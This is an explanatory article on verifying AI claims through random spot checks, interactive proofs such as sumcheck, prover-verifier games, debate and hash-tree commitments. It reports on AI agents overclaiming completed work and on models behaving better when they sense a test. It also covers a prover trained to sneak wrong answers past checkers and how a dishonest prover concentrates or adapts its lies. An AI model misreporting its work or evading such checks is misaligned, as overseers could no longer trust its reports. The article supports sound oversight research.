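# Challenge-response verification of claims made by and about AI systems

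## What challenge-response is and when random checks work

Challenge-response verification tests a claim by asking the claimant for something it could not have prepared and judging the claim by the reply. Suppose a company gives an AI system 1,000 invoices to check against its bank statements. The system reports that it has checked all 1,000 and that every one is right. Nobody at the company has time to repeat the work.

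The company can read the report closely, looking for totals that do not add up or a month that the text skips. This is passive detection, which means judging a claim from material that already exists. But a false report can read as well as a true one. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents, models that carry out a task on their own with software tools, hand in such reports. They gave twelve models file-review jobs and used the log of each run to see which files the agent had opened. In 67.9% of the runs the agent skipped at least one file, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. Of the reports on those incomplete reviews, 80.4% either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap, so a reader without the logs would have had no notice of it.

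The company can also wait until the AI delivers its work, then pick 60 invoices at random and ask which bank line matches each one, with the date and amount. This request is a challenge. A reviewer then compares the cited lines with the bank's own statements. The timing of the challenge matters as much as its randomness, because if the reviewer had named the 60 invoices beforehand, the AI could have checked those carefully and skimmed the other 940.

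Even when a challenge is well timed, the AI may look at invoice 412 for the first time when asked about it. A good reply therefore shows that the invoice is right but is weak evidence that the AI did the work it reported. Checking whether it did the work requires additional techniques, such as a commitment (a short message that binds the claimant to its full answer before it learns the question) or rewinding a model to an earlier saved state.

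### Claim, challenge, response, decision

Computer scientists call the party that makes the claim the prover and the party that tests it the verifier. The prover is usually the stronger of the two and the one that nobody has reason to trust. Every scheme of this kind, whatever else it involves, runs through four steps:

1. The prover makes a claim, which then stays fixed.
2. The verifier issues a challenge that the prover could not predict.
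3. The prover responds.
4. The verifier accepts, rejects or asks again, by a rule that it chose in advance.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets out these steps for a person who questions a large language model. Under its rules, a revised answer starts a new review, because otherwise the model could patch its claim wherever a question happened to expose a problem. If the person runs out of time before enough checks have passed, they reject the claim, which means only that it has not earned acceptance.

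A scheme's quality depends on its completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover with high probability, and soundness means that it rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) formally requires these probabilities to be at least 1 − ε_c and 1 − ε_s respectively, where the errors ε_c and ε_s add up to less than one. This condition excludes verifiers that ignore the replies. The errors add up to exactly one for a verifier that accepts everything (ε_c = 0, ε_s = 1) and for one that tosses a coin (both ½). Completeness deliberately covers only a single honest prover, while soundness must hold against every possible prover, including one that adapts its lies to earlier questions.

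These ideas took shape in the 1980s. In login protocols, a server sent a fresh value that only someone with the right secret could answer, so an eavesdropper could not get in by replaying an old login. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover about a mathematical statement. Since about 2018 researchers have applied this scheme to AI oversight, with a model as the prover and a person or a weaker model as the verifier.

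AI systems claim that an answer is right, or that they have done the work they report. People and companies make claims about AI systems and their outputs, such as which model is answering a customer's requests, what a remote computer calculated, or whether the face on a video call belongs to a live person. Several things can make a false claim fail: algebra, an answer that the prover had to commit to before hearing the question, a rival AI with a reason to expose the lie, a contradiction between two answers, a record outside the prover's control, or a performance that is hard to fake.

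### How many checks are enough

The invoice case needs nothing more than a random draw, and one formula gives its strength. If a fraction e of the items is false, one random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − e, and k independent checks all miss them with probability

(1 − e)^k

With 5% of the invoices false, which is 50 out of 1,000, 60 checks give 0.95^60, or about 0.046. The reviewer misses every false invoice 4.6% of the time and finds at least one the rest of the time. (Strictly, the formula holds for draws that may repeat. Sixty different invoices do slightly better and miss 4.2% of the time.)

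The arithmetic is the same wherever people sample. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a table from the US government's food safety inspectors, rests on it. So does a proposal for AI laboratories, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), under which auditors would question a laboratory's staff to find out whether any human still understands the research. The number of randomly chosen audits depends on how much of the work would fail:

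| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula does not include the total number of items, so sampling takes little work even when the collection is very large. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2011) uses sampling to test whether a storage company still holds a customer's file. If the company has corrupted 1% of a 10,000-block file, checking 460 random blocks detects the corruption with probability above 99%. Checking 460 blocks would also be enough for a file of ten million blocks with the same share corrupted.

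Much smaller samples can be useful if the prover expects to deal with the verifier repeatedly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies spot checks to companies that train or run AI models for a client. If 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation are bad, a client who samples 1% of the blocks (ten) catches the company about 65% of the time. That is poor for a single test, but if the company cheats at the same rate on three jobs, the chance of catching it at least once rises to about 96%, and one catch is enough to end the client's trust.

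These figures all apply to a checker who never makes mistakes. If the invoice reviewer recognises only nine in ten false invoices, the miss rate for 60 checks rises from 4.6% to 6.3%, which is tolerable. False alarms do more harm. A reviewer who wrongly faults a good invoice 1% of the time, and rejects the batch at the first fault, will reject a flawless batch 45% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail, so the soundness target sets a minimum number of checks and the completeness target sets a maximum.

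### The concentrated lie

Now suppose that only one of the 1,000 invoices is false. A random sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the reviewer would have to check 950 invoices, which is almost as much work as checking them all.

Sixty random checks have a soundness error of 94% against the AI's claim that all 1,000 invoices are right. If all 60 come back clean, they support the weaker claim that fewer than about 5% of the invoices are false. That is enough if the company wants to know whether the AI did a decent job overall, but the checks are almost no help if it fears a single fraudulent payment.

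Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem with a language model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The claim breaks up into 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and a schedule with a single conflict violates only one of them. In their example, the organizer has time for 20 checks. If the organizer checks a requirement correctly nine times in ten, more than 300 randomly chosen checks must pass to keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule to at most 5%. Checking the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and, if the organizer's errors are independent, would miss a single conflict just 1% of the time.

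A prover who knows that the verifier checks only a sample will deliberately concentrate the lie in a few items. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models a nuclear plant operator who empties as few containers as possible and falsifies those. According to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the International Atomic Energy Agency chooses a sample large enough to give inspectors a good chance of hitting at least one falsified item if the falsified items together yield a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for a bomb. This works because a smaller theft wouldn't provide enough material to do the harm. A crude equivalent for invoices is to check every large payment and sample the small ones.

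When a tiny corruption could do serious harm, the verifier can sometimes rearrange the data so that only a larger one could. *Robust Remote Data Checking* (Curtmola, Khan and Burns, 2008) does this for stored files with error-correcting codes. Before uploading a file, the customer splits it into groups of blocks and adds redundant blocks to each. If a group has four data blocks and two redundant ones, the customer can recover from the loss of any two, so the storage company has to destroy three to do lasting damage. A random sample would probably miss three deleted blocks, so the customer also shuffles and encrypts the redundant blocks to hide which blocks belong together. The company then has to delete blocks more or less at random until some group loses three, which takes so many deletions that a spot check finds them. Ateniese and colleagues estimate that, for reasonable settings, the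 coding cuts the chance of a successful attack from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion. For computations, the sumcheck protocol gets a similar effect from algebra, because a prover who claims a false total has to supply a polynomial that differs from the true one almost everywhere.

A list of invoices has no such structure, since invoice 412 can be wrong without affecting the others. A control total helps a little, because if the invoices must add up to what left the bank account, hiding one false amount requires a second that offsets it. Otherwise the reviewer has to choose which invoices to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* recommends using warning signs to decide what to audit when failures are rare. Targeted checks carry no guarantee, however, because a clever prover can steer suspicion away from the bad item. Zhang and colleagues combine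 random and targeted checks. If the verifier picks half of its questions at random and bases the other half on its suspicions, in an order the prover cannot predict, each question is at least half as likely to catch an error as a purely random one, and the targeted questions can add to that chance.

### What a challenge needs

A random draw of invoices does well on four counts where other challenges often fall short.

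The prover must be unable to predict the challenge. For invoices, a random number generator can ensure this, but when people are to be questioned, scheduling the meeting can give them warning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that auditors prepare without telling the staff concerned, then give them too little notice of the meeting to cram. The auditors may also depart from their agenda when an answer sounds rehearsed. If the meeting does not take place in time, the work would stay on hold, just as it would after a failed audit.

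The prover also shouldn't be able to recognise a test and behave well only then. This matters much more for a service that is still running than for the invoices, where the work is over before the questions come. A company that gives most customers a cheap model, but gives the advertised one to anybody who seems to be testing, will pass every test it notices. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, without being told to. Smyth and colleagues kept test-like wording out of their instructions for this reason. They point out that if models overclaim more when they think no one is watching, the true rates of overclaiming are higher than the ones measured.

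A challenge should take little effort for an honest prover to answer and much more for a dishonest one. In the storage scheme of Ateniese and colleagues, checking a 64-megabyte file by sampling takes about 0.4 seconds if the server has the file, and a server that has thrown away the requested blocks has no practical way to compute the reply. Mirsky (2022), in *DF-Captcha*, looks for the same asymmetry in suspicious video calls, where a person can turn around in a second but doing so broke the face-swapping software of the time. This gap can close as the technology improves, so this condition needs rechecking more often than the others.

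Finally, the verifier has to be able to judge the reply. Zhang and colleagues count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim and the person can carry it out. A request for clarification may guide the next question, but it isn't evidence. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that full review is worthwhile where checking an output takes much less effort than producing it, as when software copies fields out of documents, but not in work that consists mostly of judgement. The invoice matches are easy to check. The company wanted to avoid searching thousands of bank lines for the right one, and confirming a match takes only a glance. If the AI had instead delivered 1,000 opinions on which customers deserve credit, the reviewer could still draw 60 at random but would then have to form their own opinion on each.

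## Interactive proofs and models trained to give them

In an interactive proof, the prover does a calculation that would take the verifier far too long, and the verifier then asks a short series of random questions about it. Because the steps of the calculation depend on one another, a prover with a wrong result has to give a false answer to support it, then another to support the first, until it reaches a statement simple enough for the verifier to check alone. The verifier can therefore catch a single false result, which a random sample of unrelated items, such as invoices, tends to miss.

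### The sumcheck protocol

Many interactive proofs for computations rest on the sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990. It tests a claim about the sum of a polynomial's values over every combination of 0s and 1s. Take the polynomial

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃

The polynomial's values at the eight combinations are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 4, which add up to 12, a total anyone can check by hand. A polynomial with 40 variables has about a trillion combinations, but the protocol lets a verifier check the sum of its values with 40 short messages and a single evaluation of the polynomial.

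Both parties calculate modulo a prime number, here 101, so that numbers start again from 0 after 100. (The numbers in this run all stay below that.) With an honest prover, the protocol goes as follows:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 12. It leaves x₁ open, writes X for it, adds up g over the four combinations of x₂ and x₃, and sends the result, 8X³ + 2X + 1. The verifier tries 0 and 1, gets 1 and 11, and confirms that they add up to 12.
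2. The verifier draws a random number for x₁, say 2. The polynomial equals 69 there, so the prover now has to show that g sums to 69 when x₁ is 2. It leaves x₂ open and sends 34 + X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 69.
3. The verifier draws 3 for x₂, where 34 + X equals 37. The prover sends 16 + 5X for x₃, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 37.
4. The verifier draws 6 for x₃, where 16 + 5X equals 46. No variables are left, so the verifier computes g(2, 3, 6) itself, gets 16 + 12 + 18 = 46, and accepts.

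Now suppose that the prover claims 13. If it sends the true polynomial first, the values at 0 and 1 add up to 12 and the verifier rejects at once. It therefore has to send a false polynomial whose values add up to 13, such as 8X³ + 3X + 1. With the same random numbers, the two runs compare like this:

| | Honest prover, claiming 12 | Dishonest prover, claiming 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Message for x₁ | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 8X³ + 3X + 1 |
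| Its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| Its value at 2 | 69 | 71 |
| Message for x₂ | 34 + X | 34 + 3X |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 34 + 35 = 69 | 34 + 37 = 71 |
| Its value at 3 | 37 | 43 |
| Message for x₃ | 16 + 5X | 16 + 11X |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 16 + 21 = 37 | 16 + 27 = 43 |
| Its value at 6 | 46 | 82 |
| Verifier's own value of g(2, 3, 6) | 46: accept | 46: reject |

The dishonest prover passes every check except the last. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, uses a similar run to show why the verifier cannot skip that final evaluation. Until then, the verifier has only compared the prover's messages with one another, and a dishonest prover can keep those consistent.

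### Why a lie rarely survives

The dishonest prover could have escaped detection if the verifier had drawn 0 in the first round. Its polynomial differs from the true one by X, so the two have the same value at 0, and the prover could have answered truthfully from then on. A prover can also choose a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at three values. For instance, adding 80X(X − 5)(X − 7) to the true polynomial gives one that passes the check for 13 (modulo 101) and agrees with the true polynomial at 0, 5 and 7.

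It cannot arrange four. The difference between two distinct polynomials of degree at most d is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, and such a polynomial is zero at no more than d points. The verifier knows that g has degree 3 in x₁ and degree 1 in the other two variables, and it rejects any message of higher degree. The liar therefore has at most 3 lucky numbers out of 101 in the first round and at most 1 in each of the others, so its chance of getting through is at most 5/101, or about 5%. For a polynomial with m variables, of degree at most d in each, over a field (a number system like this one) with |F| elements, the same argument gives

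soundness error ≤ md / |F|

The verifier can make a liar's chance of passing as small as it likes by choosing a larger prime. With a prime near 2¹²⁸, that chance in the example falls below one in 10³⁷, and each number in the messages takes only 16 bytes. An honest prover always passes, so the completeness error is zero.

Without the polynomials, the same plan would fail badly. Suppose the prover reported only two subtotals, one for x₁ = 0 and one for x₁ = 1, and the verifier followed up one of them at random. The true subtotals are 1 and 11. A liar could report 1 and 12, and half the time the verifier would follow up the correct one and miss the lie. With 20 variables and one such choice per variable, the verifier would catch the liar about once in a million attempts. MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026), from the same course, describes a similar scheme for circuits and calls its soundness guarantee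 "pathetic". The liar can again concentrate the lie in one place, which the polynomial prevents by forcing the liar to be wrong at 98 or more of the 101 possible values of X.

The verifier must draw each number only after receiving the prover's polynomial. If the prover knew in advance that the verifier would draw 2, it could send a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at 2.

### From sums to computations

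The protocol is useful mainly for problems that can be rewritten as the sum of a polynomial. ZKProof (2020), an initiative to standardise cryptographic proofs, gives the example of counting triangles in a network. Suppose a table records which of 1,024 people know each other, with a 1 for each pair who do and a 0 for each pair who don't. The verifier wants to know how many trios all know one another. For any three people, the product of the entries for their three pairs is 1 if they form such a trio and 0 otherwise. The sum of these products over all ordered triples is six times the number of trios, because each trio appears in six orders.

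The table can be turned into a polynomial by writing each person's number in binary, which takes ten digits. The table then assigns a value to each string of twenty 0s and 1s, and exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable has those values. Multiplying three copies of it, one for each pair in the trio, gives a polynomial in 30 variables with degree at most 2 in each, so the sumcheck protocol applies. The prover sends three numbers in each of 30 rounds. The verifier must read the table's million or so entries to evaluate the polynomial at one random point, but trying every triple would take about a billion products.

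A verifier can also turn any logical formula into a polynomial. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "y and z" becomes yz, "not y" becomes 1 − y, and "y or z" becomes y + z − yz. The verifier can then use sumcheck to test a claim about how many assignments make the formula true.

When Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff presented interactive proofs in 1985, nobody knew how much they could achieve. At the same conference, László Babai independently presented a version in which the prover sees all the verifier's random choices. Sumcheck is of this type because the verifier sends only random numbers. Lecture notes from Georgetown University explain why interactive proofs need both randomness and conversation. If the verifier's questions were not random, the prover could write out the whole exchange beforehand as an ordinary written proof. Many researchers believe that letting the verifier toss coins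 without asking questions would add little to a written proof.

Interaction and randomness together greatly extend what a verifier can check. In 1990 Adi Shamir built on sumcheck to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a fast verifier can check the answer through an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, even if the work takes exponentially long. PSPACE includes, for example, the question of which player can force a win in many board games of limited length. Researchers believe that it is far larger than the class of problems whose answers have short written proofs.

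Shamir's prover may need exponentially more time to prove an answer than to find it. This rules the method out for a company that rents computing power and wants proof that the provider did the work correctly, though it doesn't affect a theorem about what a verifier can check. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a doubly-efficient proof, in which the prover does only moderately more work than the computation requires and the verifier does much less.

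Their protocol, GKR, treats the computation as a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications arranged in layers. The prover starts with a claim about the output. A round of sumcheck turns this into claims about two random points on a polynomial that encodes the layer below. The same procedure repeats for each layer, using shared random numbers to keep the number of claims from growing. The bottom layer is the input, which the verifier already has, so it can check the final claims directly. According to MIT, the proof for a circuit of about a million gates in 20 layers is a few kilobytes. The savings depend on the circuit's shape. The number of rounds grows with the number of layers, so a computation that has to proceed one step at a time benefits less. The wiring must also be regular enough for the verifier to work it out without storing the whole circuit.

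Later work has adapted these methods to prove that a particular AI model produced an output. But every such proof requires an exact mathematical claim. The verifier must know the input and the function, and each step must translate into arithmetic. If a step consults an oracle, such as a person's opinion, the verifier has no formula to turn into a polynomial, and the classical argument fails.

### Models that prove their own answers

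The theory guarantees that some honest prover exists, but an AI model that can answer a question may still be unable to prove its answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) set out to train models that can do both, which they call Self-Proving models. In their example, a student asks a language model an algebra question and gets the reply 42. The student knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but not whether this answer is correct. A Self-Proving model gives its answer and then answers questions from a verifier, a short program that a person has written and proved sound.

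This arrangement combines two guarantees of different strength. The verifier's soundness covers every input, every wrong answer and every prover, including one that has read the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power. The model's ability to prove its answers is measured only as an average over the kinds of input it will meet, which Amit and colleagues call the model's verifiability. A model with verifiability β, facing a verifier with soundness error s, therefore gives the correct answer at least β − s of the time. If it fails to convince the verifier on a question, the user knows not to rely on that answer.

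One test of training models to prove their answers used the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 84 and 30, it is 6. The proof consists of two more numbers, here −1 and 3, such that 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side of the equation, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger. A model that claimed 3 could not satisfy the equation, because the left side is always a multiple of 6, and a model that claimed 12 would fail because 12 does not divide 30. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so soundness is perfect, and it needs no random questions.

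The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with 6.7 million parameters. Their main method, Transcript Learning, shows the model many examples in which a correct answer precedes a complete exchange that the verifier accepted. The model learns to continue the text in the same way. In a second version, the examples also included intermediate steps of the calculation. The test used pairs of numbers up to 10,000:

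| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

Learning to prove its answers lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point. Because the verifier accepts no false answer, the table also shows how often the model was right but could not prove it: 38.5% of the time without the intermediate steps, and 1.9% with them.

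Transcript Learning needs good proofs for the model to copy, which are easy to get for common divisors because a standard algorithm produces them. Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning converges on a model that can prove its answers, but only under simplifying mathematical conditions that large neural networks do not generally meet. Where there are no proofs to copy, they propose reinforcement learning, in which the model interacts with a copy of the verifier and learns from the exchanges that end in acceptance. This is harder to start because the verifier gives only a single yes or no at the end, so a model that has never produced a valid proof gets no information about what to change.

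### Verifiers that learn

Amit and colleagues could write their verifier by hand because the greatest common divisor has an exact definition. Nobody can write a similar program to check that software meets a specification written in English. One response is to train the verifier as well, by making it play against the prover.

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced this approach in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. The prover sends one message in support of an answer, and the verifier decides whether to believe it. The verifier is rewarded for being right and the prover for convincing the verifier, so if the verifier learns to ignore empty arguments, the prover should learn to give checkable ones. They tested this only on small models and small problems.

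In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to language models that solve grade-school mathematics problems. They had noticed that training a model only to get the right answer can make its reasoning harder to follow. So they trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect ones that would fool it. Over repeated rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

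People with limited time then checked the solutions. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The first result is good evidence that a small verifier can stand in for a hurried human when training a model to write clearly. The second is a warning, because the same training made the sneaky prover better at getting wrong answers past people, even as the trained verifier became harder to fool.

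The one-message game also has a theoretical weakness. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, when the players may use a wider range of strategies, the best outcome for the verifier need not be a valid proof system, and vice versa. In their version, the verifier can ask questions over several rounds. It chooses a strategy first, the prover then finds the best reply, and the score depends on the worst case rather than the average. They prove that the verifier's best strategies in this game are exactly the valid interactive proofs, up to a small tolerance. In principle, a training process that solved the game would therefore find a sound protocol by itself. Ordinary training does not solve it, because it improves average results on a limited set of examples and may settle on a strategy that is better only than similar ones.

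Their first experiment used pairs of small networks with about ten points each. The verifier had to decide whether the two were the same network with the points relabelled, and the researchers limited its abilities so that it could not always tell by itself. With several rounds of questions, it learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly, but the one-message game brought no improvement. Questions help in this task because the verifier can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other, which it cannot do if it cannot send messages.

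The second experiment was closer to practical work. Hammond and Adam-Day took programming problems with known solutions and had a model insert a subtle bug into half of the programs, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover, and the weaker GPT-4o mini judged whether each program met its description. Over eight rounds, they retrained both models on the exchanges in which the verifier had decided correctly. The best two protocols, one with a single prover and one with two provers that could not communicate with each other, improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

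Part of that gap came from the training method. The lone verifier initially rejected too many programs, and retraining it on its own correct decisions worsened this bias. When the researchers replaced some of its decisions with the true answers during training, its accuracy rose substantially. Under every protocol, the change also reduced the number of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. This count is closer to soundness than average accuracy is, but it covers only the programs in the test set and the provers that the researchers had trained.

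### Soundness that someone has proved and soundness that someone has measured

The greatest-common-divisor verifier and the GPT-4o mini verifier both accept or reject an answer after receiving information from a prover. It has been proved that no prover can fool the greatest-common-divisor verifier, whereas the evidence for trusting the GPT-4o mini verifier is that the provers it has been paired with have not fooled it very often. Hammond and Adam-Day say that their results are weaker than the theorems that inspired them and that nobody should treat the method as a guarantee of safety.

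A learned verifier's errors matter most when a prover can try repeatedly. If the verifier wrongly accepts one false solution in ten, and its mistakes are independent, a prover that submits 32 false solutions has about a 97% chance of getting at least one accepted. Training a prover against the verifier has a similar effect, because it rewards false solutions that the verifier accepts. If a verifier never accepts a false proof, allowing more attempts adds no risk.

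Several studies from 2026 measure how well language models do as verifiers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had 24 models judge whether mathematical proofs were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 91% of its own proofs and 89% of those by OpenAI's o3, while o3 correctly judged 81% of its own and 92% of Gemini's. Neither model seems to have favoured its own work much, but error rates of 8% to 19% are far too high for a verifier that a determined prover can query repeatedly.

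Unlike a proof-checking program, a model verifier can also give different verdicts when it grades the same proof more than once. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), two open models each graded the same proofs up to seven times, and the share of proofs on which all of a model's verdicts matched fell slowly with each additional grading. Some decline is inevitable when more verdicts have to agree.

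*Trust but Verify* (2026) uses the structure of an interactive proof with two language models not specially trained for it. The formal guarantees would require a verifier that reliably recognises valid replies and spots errors, and a language model is not guaranteed to do either. The study therefore claims no formal soundness and measures whether the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. Zhang and colleagues do give formal bounds, but for human verifiers. An earlier version of their theory assumed that the person checks perfectly and that each round is independent. The 2026 version drops both assumptions and allows for mistakes, but its bounds hold only if somebody has a sound estimate of how often the person errs.

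### Proofs attached to answers

When a claim can be stated exactly, a model can also supply a complete written proof for a program to check. The best-known tool is Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a mathematical argument. Amit and colleagues treat models that write such proofs as a special case of Self-Proving models. The checker reads the whole proof, so it does not need random questions.

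The checker's error messages are useful for training and for repairing failed attempts. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes one such model, Goedel-Prover-V2, which proved 88.1% of the problems in a collection of competition mathematics when it had 32 attempts at each, and 90.4% when it could revise its attempts using the error messages. Newer systems have done much better. All of these models can fail on most of their attempts without the checker accepting a false theorem.

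A person who relies on the result still has to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. *AIProver* (2026) tested models that translate ordinary mathematics into formal language. In a single pass, one small specialised model produced translations that passed the computer's check for well-formed statements in 58.9% of 771 cases, but only 4.9% also passed a check on whether they preserved the meaning. Larger systems that revise their work can do better, but a proof checker cannot catch a mistranslation, because it accepts any valid proof, even of the wrong statement.

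Researchers can sometimes prove that part of a model is correct for all inputs, which removes the need to check its answers one at a time. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) studied small learned components that answer yes-or-no questions by following chains of statements about people. For all 23 runs where training succeeded, the researchers proved that the component answers correctly for chains of any length, provided the statements do not form a loop. Lean also checked the proofs for nine of these runs.

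One failed run shows what a proof can add to testing. The component answered all 3,000 random test cases correctly when it could run until it settled on an answer. In actual use, the model reads the answer after a fixed number of steps, and by then the component was still wrong on chains of four or more statements. The attempted proof exposed the problem because it covered the number of steps, which the test had left out. The successful proofs assume that the component receives the right input, and the researchers could only measure, rather than prove, how well the model reads the original text.

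Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose attaching proofs to AI systems' decisions in regulated fields. A public authority would publish a rule in a form that a computer can evaluate, and the AI would return each answer with a proof that the answer complies. An independent program would check the proof before anyone acted on the answer. The user would also record a cryptographic commitment to the question, the answer and the proof in a log that nobody can alter, and reveal the proof only in an audit. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax calculations, the behaviour of self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations.

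The method has three acknowledged limits. It cannot handle free-form prose, it does not establish that the inputs are genuine, and it does not show that the published rule is the right one. For example, a proof can show that a tax bill follows from the declared income and the tax code, but not that the taxpayer declared all of their income.

Much of what people ask of AI systems falls outside these limits. No formula defines a fair summary, sound legal advice or a creditworthy customer, so a verifier has nothing exact to check. Other claims are precise but depend on facts that calculation alone can't establish, such as whether a caller is a live person or whether a supplier delivered the goods.

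Only some claims about the 1,000 invoices can be proved this way. "Every invoice matches a bank payment of the same amount" is an exact statement about two sets of records, so a program could check a proof of it that covers all 1,000 invoices and rules out even one without a matching payment. The proof would not show that the bank records are authentic, or that the AI had checked the invoices before it reported having done so.

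## Preventing a model from adapting its answers to the questions

A prover that receives questions one at a time can fit each answer to the questions asked so far. Suppose a model claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports this with two smaller claims, that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and that two lie between 5 and 10. The model lists 2, 3 and 5 if a judge asks about the lower range, or 5 and 7 if the judge asks about the upper range. Each list is right if "between" includes the end points, but then the total counts 5 twice. If the judge has seen only the lower list and objects to the overlap, the model can reply that the upper range starts after 5.

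The sumcheck protocol prevents a prover from changing its claim to suit the questions, because each polynomial it sends fixes what it has to defend next. Claims in ordinary language are less exact, so a debater can change what they mean. In 2019 a team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate physics puzzles in front of judges who knew less physics, and dishonest debaters often won by shifting the meaning of a word. One puzzle involved an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that once the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water and the tub overflows. The ice alone does displace more, but the ice and air together displace the same amount as before, and the overflow depends on the total. The debater used "iceberg" to mean the ice alone when the opponent questioned the displacement, and the ice and air together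 when the opponent questioned the overflow. The honest debater could explain the switch, but not reliably in the few hundred characters that the judge would read.

### Questioning an earlier copy

The team addressed this by letting a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has already claimed that there are five primes, but it does not know which part of the claim the questioner will attack. The questioner might ask it what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of <, > and =. If the copy answers "more than 5 and at most 10", the upper range contains only 7, and the claim of two primes there is false. If the copy includes 5, the ranges overlap and the two smaller claims no longer add up to five. The questioner then attacks whichever part the answer has made false.

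A copy can also answer differently each time, but then the opponent can show the judge two conflicting answers. If the copy evades a question, the opponent can quote the evasion. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what a debater chooses to quote.

In theory, debate can settle the problems in PSPACE, the class that Shamir's theorem covers, and questioning earlier copies extends it to NEXP, which researchers believe is a larger class. The proof of an answer in NEXP may be exponentially long, too long for anyone to read. A copy that always gives the same answer to the same question can replace the written proof, because the opponent can ask it for any line.

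The team could not copy its human debaters, so it proposed replaying the debate from the disputed point, or using teams of two in which one partner leaves the room before the argument starts. It had not tested the second idea. It also worried about training, where a debater would gain by being unpredictable to its opponent while still agreeing with its own earlier copies. The team suspected that this game has no stable outcome.

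### Commitments and hash trees

A commitment gives similar protection without requiring a copy of the prover. In the invoice case, the company can have the AI write down a bank line for every invoice and commit to the list before the draw, so the AI cannot wait until it sees the question to do the work. The AI could commit by sending the whole list, but a record of a large computation may have billions of entries. A hash tree commits the AI to a list of any length with a message of about 32 bytes.

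It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same string. For the invoices it works like this:

1. The AI adds blank entries to bring the list up to 1,024 and hashes each entry.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512. After ten rounds of this, one hash remains, called the root, and the AI sends it to the company.
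3. The reviewer draws invoice 412. The AI sends that entry and the ten neighbouring hashes that lie along its path to the root, 320 bytes in all.
4. The reviewer recomputes the path and accepts the entry only if the result equals the root.

To change entry 412 after the draw, the AI would need a different entry that leads to the same root, which requires two inputs with the same hash. The reviewer therefore knows that the AI wrote the entry before it received the question. The AI may still have guessed the entry, but random checks catch guessing at the usual rate. If it filled in only half of the list, about half of the drawn entries would be blank.

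### Oracles and relativizing proofs

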